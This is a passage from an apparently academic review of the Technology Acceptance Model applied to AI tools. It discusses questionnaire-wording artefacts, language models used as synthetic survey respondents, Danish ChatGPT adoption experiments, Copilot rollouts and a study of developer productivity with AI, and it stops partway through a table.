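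The wording could again explain the result. The two "use" questions ask whether the respondent would pay the vendor by credit card and would give the vendor information. Every usefulness and ease-of-use question mentions "the website", but neither use question does. Gefen and Larsen checked that the words "CDs" and "books" weren't responsible for their results, but they left "website" in.

So the kind of overlap that word counts detect can't explain the path coefficient of 0.48 in people. Common method variance could still have contributed, although Malhotra and colleagues reanalysed the same correlations and found that correcting for it didn't change which links the data supported.

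Some paths in TAM are therefore more likely than others to result from the questionnaire's wording. Researchers can reproduce the path from ease of use to usefulness from newspaper text with either set of questions, so another survey that finds this path adds little. For the path from usefulness to intention, this depends on how the survey words the questions about intention. Surveys about AI tools tend to use wording like Davis's, because researchers name the same tool and task in every question ("useful in my studies", "intend to use it in my studies"). Fishbein and Ajzen recommended this matching because it improves prediction, but some of the improvement may come from the repeated words.

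### Language models as survey respondents

Latent semantic analysis ignores grammar and word order, but current language models take both into account. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review the newer work, including a model that other researchers trained to predict correlations between survey questions. When those researchers tested it on new questions in a preregistered study, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the observed correlations between single questions and 0.84 with those between whole scales. Newer models also recover much of the structure of personality tests, where the older technique failed. Rerunning Gefen and Larsen's second test with a current model might therefore produce values higher than 0.16 and 0.03.

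Wording still doesn't determine answers. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints went together in patients but not in the text, presumably because they occur in the same people but are described in different words. In their own analysis of a 50-question personality test, pairs of questions with opposite meanings were about as similar as pairs about different traits (0.58 against 0.57). A text-based check could therefore easily misjudge a survey like the Saudi one, which asked both whether generative AI takes a lot of mental effort and whether it doesn't.

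Other researchers skip the similarity scores and have language models fill in the questionnaire, producing synthetic survey respondents, also called silicon samples. According to *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), most tests of these samples look at averages and overall distributions of answers. The paper instead examines whether the answers have the structure of the trait that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. That structure is also what matters for the Technology Acceptance Model, which is made of correlations.

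Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave a TAM questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations to four language models, all now old. In each of 500 runs per model, they picked one question and answered it at random. The model then gave its most likely answer to each remaining question, in random order, given the answers so far. All the variation between these "respondents" therefore comes from the random start and the order of the questions. For comparison, 248 Amazon shoppers took the same survey.

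| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → purchase intention | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Ease → purchase intention | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Explained variance | 18% | 44% | 20% | 37% | 60% |

Every path was positive and significant. Three of the four models passed the usual checks that the scales were reliable and distinct. LLaMA-2 did not, with an alpha of 0.41 for purchase intention. Li, Lin and colleagues take these results as evidence that language models can reason about psychology and that their answers match people's.

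The table supports a less flattering reading, that the four language models reproduced the literature better than they reproduced the actual shoppers. Ease of use mattered most to the shoppers, but the models all ranked usefulness first, as the textbooks do. The models' answers also passed the standard checks, which is a problem for acceptance surveys. A high alpha, distinct scales and significant paths show that the questions produce a consistent pattern of answers, which they may do whoever answers them.

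### The audit of 37 models

Newer language models don't close the gap. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models released up to mid-2026 against a Lithuanian survey of 263 employees about organisational change, engagement and performance. Each model was given the profiles of 100 real respondents, including age, role, education and sector, and answered all 68 questions as each person.

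A score of 1 would mean that a set of answers matched the human data perfectly on several properties at once. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that imitates the answer frequencies and correlations in a data set, scored 0.82 after being fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees. The real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89.

Several of the specific failures bear directly on TAM:

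- **Scales blur together.** In the synthetic data, 67% of pairs of subscales failed a check on whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in people. TAM researchers already struggle to separate trust from usefulness.
- **Indirect effects appear from nowhere.** Of seven indirect effects that were absent in people, four were significant in the synthetic data. The claim that ease of use works through usefulness is an indirect effect, so synthetic respondents could easily confirm it whether or not it is true.
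- **Answers vary too little.** The spread of a respondent's answers was 0.79 in the synthetic data and 1.19 in people.
- **Predictions don't transfer.** A regression trained on synthetic answers predicted real employees worse than simply guessing the average would have done.

The survey wasn't about technology. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran most models with little or no reasoning, and in a check on six models, more reasoning raised the score for three and lowered it for the other three.

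*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) is closer to technology acceptance. One of its two surveys measures attitudes to automated cars with factors from UTAUT and UTAUT2, including performance expectancy, social influence and intention, and the other is about light electric vehicles. The researchers hid some of each person's answers and asked three current language models to fill them in. Their baseline was a simple program that picks whichever answer is closest in meaning to one the person has already given.

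The language models always beat the baseline on the automated-car survey, but on the other survey they did no better than the baseline when only 20% of the answers were known. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl note that the automated-car data are public and the other data aren't, so the models may have been trained on the automated-car data. A model that has too few of a person's answers and wasn't trained on the data may rely on similarity of wording.

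Answers generated by language models could also distort studies of differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the synthetic answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found no such exaggeration on average when they changed a respondent's role or education, so the problem may depend on the topic and the group. A researcher who used synthetic respondents to study whether men and women accept AI differently would still risk mistaking a stereotype for a real difference.

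### What researchers can do about it

The simplest remedy for common method variance is to avoid measuring everything at once. Sharma and colleagues note that using different sources, or the same source at different times, reduces the threat. A survey could ask about usefulness in March and intention in April. But people change their minds in between, so reduced bias wouldn't explain all of a drop in correlation. The same ambiguity applies to the weaker correlation that Davis and colleagues found in 1989 when they measured use 14 weeks after intention.

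Measuring use from server logs reduces the questionnaire's influence further, because the logs don't depend on the respondent's mood, her habit of ticking high numbers or the wording of the questions.

Neither remedy helps with overlap between the questions about usefulness and the questions about intention. A respondent who answers two nearly synonymous questions a month apart will tend to answer them alike. Changing the questions makes more sense. The 2003 shopping survey asked about a concrete commitment, paying by credit card, and the wording of that question had little connection with usefulness. A chatbot survey could ask whether someone would pay for the subscription themselves if their employer cancelled it. Tools like Yanitski and Westbury's can flag redundant questions before anyone answers them.

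Researchers can also control for wording statistically, though the methods are still rough. Gefen and Larsen constrained each question in the 2003 survey to relate to its scale as it did in the text. When the text came from general newspapers, the model's misfit rose from 62.8 to 138.3, far more than chance would produce, so people's answers contain something that the text lacks. Their figures for the business articles contradict each other. The test also covers only how the questions group together, and doesn't estimate the path from usefulness to intention with the effect of wording removed.

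Lehtonen, Buder-Gröndahl and Nordhoff offer a more practical check in *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*. They generated answers to the automated-car survey from similarity of wording alone, which accounted for 40% of the correlations in the human data. Comparing the two sets of correlations shows where wording may have inflated the links between factors. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) uses such information in a factor analysis without treating it as evidence from respondents. It turns the text into a prior, a starting expectation that people's answers can override.

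Subtracting the part of a correlation that wording predicts would probably overcorrect. "Saves me time" and "I will keep using it" may be close in everyday English because people do keep using things that save them time. Using the raw correlation means counting all of that shared meaning as evidence about the respondents, while correcting it means counting none, so it makes sense to report both.

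## Whether believing an AI tool useful leads people to use it

Suppose the housing analyst rates her chatbot 6 out of 7 for usefulness and a colleague rates it 3. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) predicts that the analyst plans to use it more than the colleague does, and that she will use it more. It also implies the stronger claim that if the department persuaded the colleague to raise his rating from 3 to 6, he would use the chatbot more.

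Most acceptance surveys test whether people's beliefs about a tool predict their plans to use it, and one questionnaire is enough for that. Researchers have to measure use later, preferably from the system's records, to find out whether those plans predict use. They have to run an experiment to find out whether changing a belief changes use.

### 18,000 Danish workers

For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 18,000 people in Denmark between November 2023 and January 2024. They invited about 100,000 workers from 11 occupations in which ChatGPT seemed likely to save time, including teaching, journalism, accounting and software development. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, sent the invitations to people's official digital mailboxes and linked the answers to registers of earnings, education,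 wealth and work history. At the time of the survey, ChatGPT was about a year old, and its free version ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's.

This survey avoids the main weakness of campus surveys, because its sample included many people who had never used a chatbot. Of the respondents, 41% had used ChatGPT for work. The researchers also randomly varied the size of the prize for taking part. Larger prizes brought in more people, but their answers were no different, which suggests that the survey did not simply attract enthusiasts.

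Humlum and Vestergaard gave workers six tasks typical of their occupation and asked, for each one, whether ChatGPT could halve the time it took them without lowering the quality. On average, workers thought it could for about 32% of the tasks. They also reported whether they had used ChatGPT for each task before and whether they intended to in the next two weeks. The researchers were not testing TAM and used neither of Davis's scales.

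| Worker's own expected time savings | Had used ChatGPT for the task | Intended to use it within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Men, large savings | 23% | 28% |
| Men, small or no savings | 8% | 6% |
| Women, large savings | 13% | 17% |
| Women, small or no savings | 4% | 3% |

Both men and women were more than four times as likely to plan on using ChatGPT for a task if they expected large time savings. Yet workers did not plan to use it for most of the tasks where they expected such savings. This is partly because they did not expect to do about a fifth of those tasks in the next two weeks. For the rest, they did not plan to use ChatGPT even though they said the free tool could halve their working time.

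Whether workers had already used ChatGPT predicted their plans to use it better than the savings they expected from it. Workers who had never used it expected large savings in 31% of tasks, compared with 33% for those who had. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that the never-users planned to use it for only 3.3% of the tasks where they expected large savings, while workers who had tried it planned to use it for 8.3% of the tasks where they expected *small or no* savings.

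### Comparing 0.27 with 0.56

Across all the tasks, expected time savings correlated 0.27 with intended use and 0.19 with prior use. Both correlations look very low compared with the average from the ChatGPT acceptance surveys that Santini and colleagues pooled.

| | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled surveys, usefulness and intention | 0.56 | 31% |
| Denmark, time savings and intended use | 0.27 | 7% |
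| Denmark, time savings and prior use | 0.19 | 4% |

Much of the difference could come from how the researchers asked the questions, so it does not show that acceptance surveys exaggerate the role of usefulness fourfold.

The Danish workers answered yes or no, which limits how high the correlation can go. They expected large savings in 32% of tasks but planned to use ChatGPT in only about 10%. Even if every planned use had been for a task with large expected savings, workers would have had no plan to use ChatGPT for two thirds of those tasks. The highest possible correlation was therefore about 0.50, which is below 0.56.

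Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would have been on a finer scale. They assume that people's opinions vary by degree and follow a bell curve, and that people answer yes when their opinion passes some threshold. On those assumptions, the Danish answers imply correlations of about 0.52 with intended use and 0.39 with prior use. These figures are rough because the assumptions can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. Still, the estimate for intended use is close to the pooled result.

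The strength of the link also depends on who is surveyed. Among workers who had used ChatGPT, the published percentages imply a correlation of about 0.35 between expected savings and intention, with each treated as a yes-or-no answer. Among those who had never used it, the correlation is about 0.11, because hardly any of them planned to start, whatever they believed. A survey of only current users would therefore have found a stronger link. Such surveys can also understate the link if they miss people with low opinions of the tool, but in Denmark the never-users' opinions weren't low.

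Three other differences are harder to put a number on:

- Halving the time is only one way for a tool to be useful. Someone might value ChatGPT for better ideas, or avoid it because checking the output is tedious.
- A single answer about a single task contains more random error than an average of six answers, and random error lowers a correlation.
- Acceptance surveys often use similar wording for usefulness and intention, which can raise the correlation. "Can halve the time" and "intend to use in the next two weeks" have less in common.

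So the Danish correlations don't show that the pooled 0.56 is false. The percentages are a bigger problem for forecasting adoption with TAM, because a correlation measures whether people who rate a tool as more useful have stronger plans to use it. It can be high even if most people who consider the tool useful never open it.

### From intention to recorded use

According to TAM, intention leads to use. The Danish figure of 0.19 can't test this because it concerns use before the survey. A follow-up two weeks later comes closer to testing it. In the main survey, workers who had received no extra information from the researchers planned to use ChatGPT for 10.4% of their tasks. In the follow-up, workers in this group reported using it for 7.9%. Reported use was therefore about a quarter lower than planned use, though only about a third of the workers completed the follow-up. The averages also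 can't show whether the people who used ChatGPT were the ones who had planned to.

To test whether belief leads to use, researchers have to follow individuals, ideally without relying on their memories. Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, asked users of an e-mail system about their beliefs and intentions, and 15 weeks later measured their actual usage as well as asking them to report it. TAM was valuable for predicting intentions. But the results suggested that self-reported usage may be a poor substitute for actual usage, which is a problem for a literature that has mostly relied on self-reports.

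How well self-reports substitute for usage records depends on the question. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time. People seem to be much better at reporting whether they used something at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a random selection of students to use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. This raised use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account records and by 60.9 points according to the students.

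That is more reason to trust the Danish follow-up, which asked whether people had used ChatGPT for particular tasks, than to trust surveys that ask people to rate how often they use AI. Even in the student experiment, the close match is between group averages, where individual errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

Several recent studies have detailed records of AI use, but they mostly set out to measure productivity, not to test intentions. They do show how often people leave a tool unused after someone has given it to them:

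- In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms allocated licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot at random. In the final two months, about 37% of the workers with a licence used it in a given week. The researchers caution that this was an early version and that workers may have used other AI tools.
- In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba received an assistant that suggested replies. On a typical day, an agent used its suggestions in about 29% of chats.

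Neither study shows whether the people who ignored the tool had planned to use it. The Italian study of software developers, *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, compared stated intentions with both self-reported and observed use in an early phase, and found "reasonable alignment". But all the developers in its main survey already used generative AI, so they were intending to continue a habit. The researchers acknowledge that records from the developers' programming software would have been better evidence.

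Davis and colleagues found in 1989 that intention correlated more weakly with use when 14 weeks separated the two, so people's plans to use a chatbot may not reliably predict whether they later use it.

### Telling workers that ChatGPT saves time

Humlum and Vestergaard included an experiment to test whether belief causes use, because even a perfect correlation between belief and recorded use would not show this. After workers had judged the six tasks, a randomly chosen group saw their own answers beside experts' assessments of the same tasks, with a short explanation of each assessment. A journalist who doubted that ChatGPT could speed up a particular task might learn that the experts disagreed. The control group saw only a summary of its own answers.

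Some workers already agreed with the experts and had little to learn, so the analysis compares the treatment's effect on workers with different starting beliefs:

Outcome = β₀ + β₁ × Deviation + β₂ × Treated + β₃ × (Treated × Deviation) + error

Deviation is the worker's initial belief minus the experts' assessment, averaged over the six tasks. It is −1 for a worker who dismissed ChatGPT for all six tasks, wrongly in the experts' view. Treated is 1 for workers who saw the experts' assessments and 0 for the others. β₃, the coefficient of interest, should be negative if the information makes pessimists more positive. The table reverses its sign, so a positive number means a move in the experts' direction. The last column multiplies the change in belief by β₁, the link between initial beliefs and the outcome. This gives the change in the outcome that we would expect if that link were entirely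 causal.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Expected if the link is causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about own time savings | 0.149 | 0.13 to 0.17 | – |
| Intended use | 0.014 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 0.027 |
| Belief two weeks later | 0.087 | 0.04 to 0.13 | – |
| Use during those two weeks | −0.015 | −0.05 to 0.02 | 0.009 to 0.016 |

The information changed workers' beliefs, and more than half of that change lasted two weeks, but there was no detectable effect on use. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as confirmation that obstacles such as employer restrictions were keeping workers from acting on their beliefs.

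The last column needs more caution because the change in belief was modest. Even for someone who had dismissed ChatGPT for all six tasks, 0.149 amounts to a change of mind about less than one task. Since beliefs were only loosely linked to use, a change of that size would be expected to have a tiny effect on use, well inside the interval. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between belief having no effect and belief having the effect the correlation suggests. Humlum and Vestergaard note the same about intentions in their appendix.

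The experiment rules out a strong version of TAM. If workers had started using ChatGPT for even half of the tasks they changed their minds about, use would have risen by at least 0.04, which is outside the interval. So persuading people that a chatbot saves time is not a quick way to get them to use it.

A defender of TAM could reply that two weeks is too short, because people need an occasion to try a new tool, and perhaps another if it disappoints them. In a large survey of German firms in June 2024, Menkhoff (2025, *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*) randomly told some firms about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and told others how widely firms in their industry had adopted AI. Both kinds of information raised beliefs about AI's potential. A year later, they had also made adoption more likely in firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

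This is the best experimental evidence that changing a belief about usefulness can change behaviour. The role of authority makes sense, because a managing director who becomes convinced can buy the software, while the housing analyst may have to ask for permission. But the outcome measured is whether a firm adopts AI, not whether a person uses it, so the result supports the idea behind TAM more than the model itself. News about an industry's adoption could also work by making a firm afraid of falling behind, without making AI seem more useful.

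In another experiment, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect on their intentions to adopt AI or argue for it, and the researchers could rule out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations. A video about AI displacing workers lowered those intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

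The productivity video probably had little room to improve managers' views, because over 70% of them already felt positive about AI. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it. The video about job losses made managers see fewer benefits and more risks, and each of these changes accounted for about half of the drop in intentions. TAM would predict that seeing fewer benefits weakens intentions, but it doesn't include perceived risk, which appears to have mattered just as much. The researchers did not randomly vary perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, so the equal split depends on statistical assumptions. They also did not measure what managers went on to do.

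### What workers said was stopping them

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT for tasks they expected it to help them finish in half the time. Of these workers, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology.

The reasons varied a good deal by occupation:

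| | No planned use despite large savings | Needed training | Employer restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 82% | 33% | 61% |
| Teachers | 61% | 66% | 5% |
| Office clerks | 62% | 45% | 26% |
| Software developers | 35% | 25% | 48% |

The first column covers tasks that workers expected to do in the next two weeks. The other two columns show how often people without plans gave each reason.

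TAM can't fairly be faulted for failing to predict use where employers ban a tool, because Davis designed the model for tools that people are free to use or ignore. A financial adviser whose bank has blocked ChatGPT isn't making the kind of choice the model describes. But only 5% of the teachers mentioned restrictions, so bans can't explain why teachers had no plans to use ChatGPT for most of the tasks where they thought it would save them a lot of time.

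The teachers' usual reason was a need for training, which might count in TAM as low perceived ease of use. If a teacher believes that ChatGPT would halve her marking time but take a lot of effort to learn, the model predicts a weak intention to use it. The Danish survey tested only one of TAM's two beliefs, usefulness, and had no questions about ease of use, so it leaves this possibility open.

In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), facilitating conditions affect use directly rather than through intention. Training and website access both seem to qualify, so the Danish findings count less against UTAUT than against TAM, in which other factors can affect use only by changing the two beliefs. But if researchers could call any obstacle a facilitating condition after the fact, no result would count against UTAUT. They would have to measure the conditions in advance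 and show that these predict who uses the tool.

The reasons people give are also weak evidence of what causes their behavior. ChatGPT requires no special technical training, and someone who can't be bothered to use it may say "I would need training" because that sounds more respectable. Humlum and Vestergaard suspected some reluctance of this kind because workers who had tried ChatGPT cited a need for training much less often.

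### Why fewer women used ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap narrowed only to 14 points after they accounted for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and to 12 points when they also compared people at the same workplace with a similar mix of tasks.

Women did not rate ChatGPT as less useful than men did, so perceived usefulness does not explain the gender gap in use. Women expected it to halve their own working time in 33% of tasks and men in 32%. Adjusting for beliefs about time savings left the gap at 11.8 points. Women were less certain of their judgements, however, and also adjusting for uncertainty reduced the gap to 10.4 points. Standard TAM questionnaires measure how useful people think a tool is but not how sure they are, so they would have missed this difference.

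Among people who didn't plan to use ChatGPT, women more often said they needed training, while men more often cited employer restrictions and data confidentiality. But Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*, which describes an earlier draft of the study, reports that men signed up more often for a sheet explaining how to use ChatGPT in their job. Offering instructions to everyone might therefore widen the gap in use between men and women.

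The experiment offers some support for TAM. The expert assessments reduced the gap between women's beliefs and the experts' by 22%, compared with 9% for men, and women's intentions also rose. The rise, 0.033 on the same scale as before, was statistically significant and about the size expected from the link between women's beliefs and intentions. Men's intentions didn't change. Two weeks later, the beliefs of women and men had shifted by about the same amount, and neither group had detectably increased its use. This comparison of subgroups needs repeating, but it suggests that changing a belief can change an intention without changing behaviour.

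### Changing training and access instead

If obstacles hold people back, removing them should increase use even when nobody's opinion of the tool changes. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations in late 2024, this time about all AI chatbots. By then only about 6% of employers banned them, and 43% encouraged their use.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
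|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% | – |
| Provided training | 69% | – |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The figures compare workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation. Encouragement, the cheapest measure, was associated with more use than either training or a company chatbot. The pattern also held when the researchers used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy, so it doesn't just reflect enthusiasts remembering more encouragement.

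The employers weren't chosen at random, though, and those that promote chatbots may have more use for them. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use also reported larger time savings and better quality. Perhaps encouragement makes people see chatbots as more useful and therefore use them more, as TAM predicts. Or it may simply reassure them that they won't get into trouble. The survey can't separate these explanations. At a US college, Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found signs of both. Adoption was higher among groups of students who were more convinced that AI helps them learn, and students said they would use AI less under stricter rules.

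In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, one could choose to use a language model, and one had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Training raised use from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than those who had access alone. Students who had access without training did no better than those without AI.

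Ten minutes of instruction increased the law students' use of the tool, whereas knowing the experts' opinion for two weeks had not increased use among the Danish workers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students had the tool in front of them and used it within the hour, while the workers had to remember to use ChatGPT back at the office. The training may also have worked partly by convincing students that the model was useful or easy to use.

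Most people use a tool when researchers make it very easy to reach. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants had a guided tutorial and an AI assistant built into their task page, and the estimates imply that more than 80% used the assistant. The paper notes that adoption may be more unequal in real workplaces, where access, norms and incentives differ. Many US workers still seem to want more help than they get. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026) reports that a sizeable share consider AI training important, based on a New York Fed survey from November 2025.

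A much larger trial could show whether training works through beliefs. In *Moving Laggards*, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers from the bank BBVA and from OpenAI, registered an experiment with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank. Employees would receive AI training, e-mails suggesting ways to use AI, both or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each person sends to OpenAI's tools, according to system records, and a short final survey measures perceived usefulness and time savings. If the training increases both messages and perceived usefulness, that would fit TAM. If messages increase but opinions stay the same, training must also work in some other way, such as by making the tool easier to use or giving people permission to experiment. But the survey is voluntary, and employees who ignored the training may also ignore the survey.

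## How using an AI tool changes the belief that it is useful

In the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), beliefs about a tool affect its use, but use also affects those beliefs. After a month with a chatbot, a housing analyst will probably rate it higher than she did at the start if it wrote good drafts, and lower if it kept inventing arrears figures. A survey that measures belief and use at the same time mixes the two effects.

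### Expectation and confirmation

Davis designed TAM for people meeting a system for the first time. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, asked why people who have already accepted a system go on using it or give it up. The answer adapts expectation confirmation theory, which came from research on consumers. Its central variable is confirmation, which a theory guide from Newcastle University quotes as "the congruence between expectation and actual performance". The model has five links:

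- Confirmation affects how useful people now think the system is.
- Confirmation and usefulness both affect satisfaction.
- Satisfaction and usefulness both affect the intention to continue.

A survey of online banking users supported all five hypotheses. In this model, past use shapes the belief that a tool is useful, and that belief leads to future use. Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same experience. If a draft takes twenty minutes with an AI tool, an analyst who expected it in ten may lower her rating of the tool's usefulness, while a colleague who expected nothing may raise his.

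Researchers disagree about how people combine what they expected with what they got. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (2014) compares six possible rules because earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Under assimilation, people's judgements drift towards what they expected, so an analyst who expected to need ten minutes and needed fifteen may remember it as about ten. Under contrast, people exaggerate the gap between expectation and experience. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use*, which measured perceived usefulness twice among 1,113 people, supports a mixture in which people play down small gaps, exaggerate large ones, and give different weights to disappointments and pleasant surprises.

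### What the feedback does to a correlation

A small made-up model shows how much this return path can matter:

Use = b × Usefulness + error

Usefulness = g × Use + error

If the two errors are unrelated and equally large, then once beliefs and use have settled, the correlation between them is:

(b + g) / √((1 + b²) × (1 + g²))

Suppose a one-point rise in perceived usefulness raises use by 0.3 (b = 0.3). If use has no effect on perceived usefulness (g = 0), the correlation between the two is 0.29. If a one-point rise in use also raises perceived usefulness by 0.3 (g = 0.3), the correlation is 0.55. A researcher who regressed use on perceived usefulness would then also get a coefficient of 0.55, and would overestimate the effect of belief on use by more than 80%.

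Feedback can also hide the effect of belief on use. If heavy users run into faults that light users never see, g is negative. With g at −0.2, the correlation falls to 0.09, although the effect is as strong as before.

Researchers can begin to separate the effect of use on belief from the effect of belief on use by surveying the same people repeatedly. A cross-lagged panel model tests whether earlier use predicts later belief among people who held the same belief at the start, and whether earlier belief predicts later use among people who used the tool equally at the start. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study in which people rated a chatbot as more useful over successive sessions, recommends such models for testing whether changes in perception predict later changes in behaviour.

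*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a large software company that randomly gave some engineers three weeks of access to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant they had never used. Using the tool significantly increased their belief that such tools are useful and enjoyable, but did not change their trust in AI-generated code. The main weakness is that many participants dropped out. The study started with 228 engineers, but the final analysis covers only 106, of whom 35 had new access and 29 had none. Engineers who disliked the tool and stopped using it may be missing from the results. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

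### Two Copilot rollouts

In 2025, the North Carolina Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that Fraunhofer also tested. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports surveys of them taken before any training or access and again eight weeks later. Before the pilot, 81% had little or no experience with Copilot. The analysis covers 124 people who answered both surveys, and groups them into three types by their first answers, which were on scales from 1 to 5.

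| Group at the start | People | Usefulness, before and after | Intention, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 35 | 3.05, 3.05 | 3.09, 3.36 |
| Cautiously Positive | 70 | 4.01, 3.81 | 3.91, 4.07 |
| Champions | 19 | 4.75, 3.95 | 4.66, 4.17 |
| Everyone | 124 | 3.85, 3.62 | 3.80, 3.88 |

Perceived usefulness fell significantly overall. Intention to use, ease of use and trust rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. When Shoghli and colleagues regrouped people by their second answers, 40% of the Skeptics had moved up a group and 68% of the Champions had moved down. They interpret these shifts as expectation confirmation, with Copilot exceeding the Skeptics' low expectations and disappointing the Champions.

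Some of that movement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. Someone who happens to answer generously one day is classed as a Champion but will probably give more ordinary answers the next time. Champions, the highest group, and Skeptics, the lowest, could also move in only one direction.

This can't explain why the overall average fell, but the wording of the questions might. The first survey asked whether Copilot "will improve my job performance", while the second asked about experience so far. People can more easily agree that software will help them than that it already has. The study also had no comparison group without Copilot.

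The steady intention is hard to explain with TAM. Perceived usefulness fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Given that usefulness had a total effect of about 0.50 on intention in the pooled ChatGPT surveys, intention should have fallen by about 0.1 points, but it rose by 0.08. One explanation is that people had learned which tasks Copilot was good for. The published percentages imply that about 74% had expected to use it for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. For presentations, the share fell from 62% to 34%, while for summarizing it rose from 88% to 92%. An employee who has stopped using Copilot for charts may rate it as less useful in general and still plan to summarize her e-mails with it every day.

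According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 77% of participants in the Australian government's Copilot trial were satisfied and wanted to continue, although Copilot's functions in Excel and Outlook had not met expectations.

Scientists at Fraunhofer rated usefulness significantly higher in spring 2025 than in late 2024, with an average rise of 0.42 standard deviations. The rise among administrative staff was nearly as large, at 0.38 standard deviations, but could be due to chance.

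The two studies could both be right, because they cover different periods. The North Carolina employees first answered before they had Copilot, so their initial ratings reflected expectations. Fraunhofer had handed out its licences about six months before the first of these two surveys, so any early disappointment may already have passed.

Because the scientists' ratings of Copilot's reliability did not improve, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the scientists learned which tasks to give it. But few people answered both surveys, and those who had given up on Copilot had little reason to answer the second, so the rise may partly reflect who replied. Schmidt and colleagues also counted eight updates to Copilot over the period, so the scientists in the spring were rating a somewhat different product.

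### Whether experience makes the belief accurate

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced programmers' beliefs about AI tools become more accurate with use. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

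| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 119. The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%.

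The measured times, which contradicted the developers' impression, came mostly from their own records, and screen recordings gave nearly the same result. But a developer who knows that a bug took two hours to fix with AI has fixed it only once, and has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer (their forecasts correlated about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the difference AI made. The small change from 24% to 20% is consistent with assimilation, though the trial did not test that explanation.

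The slowdown was measured on large, old projects that the developers knew well, with more than a million lines of code on average. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they had done before, and they warn against concluding that AI slows down most programmers. The mistaken belief is probably more general than the slowdown, because in any job it is hard to imagine how the work would have gone without AI.

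In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar error on everyday tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or answering a simple question. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
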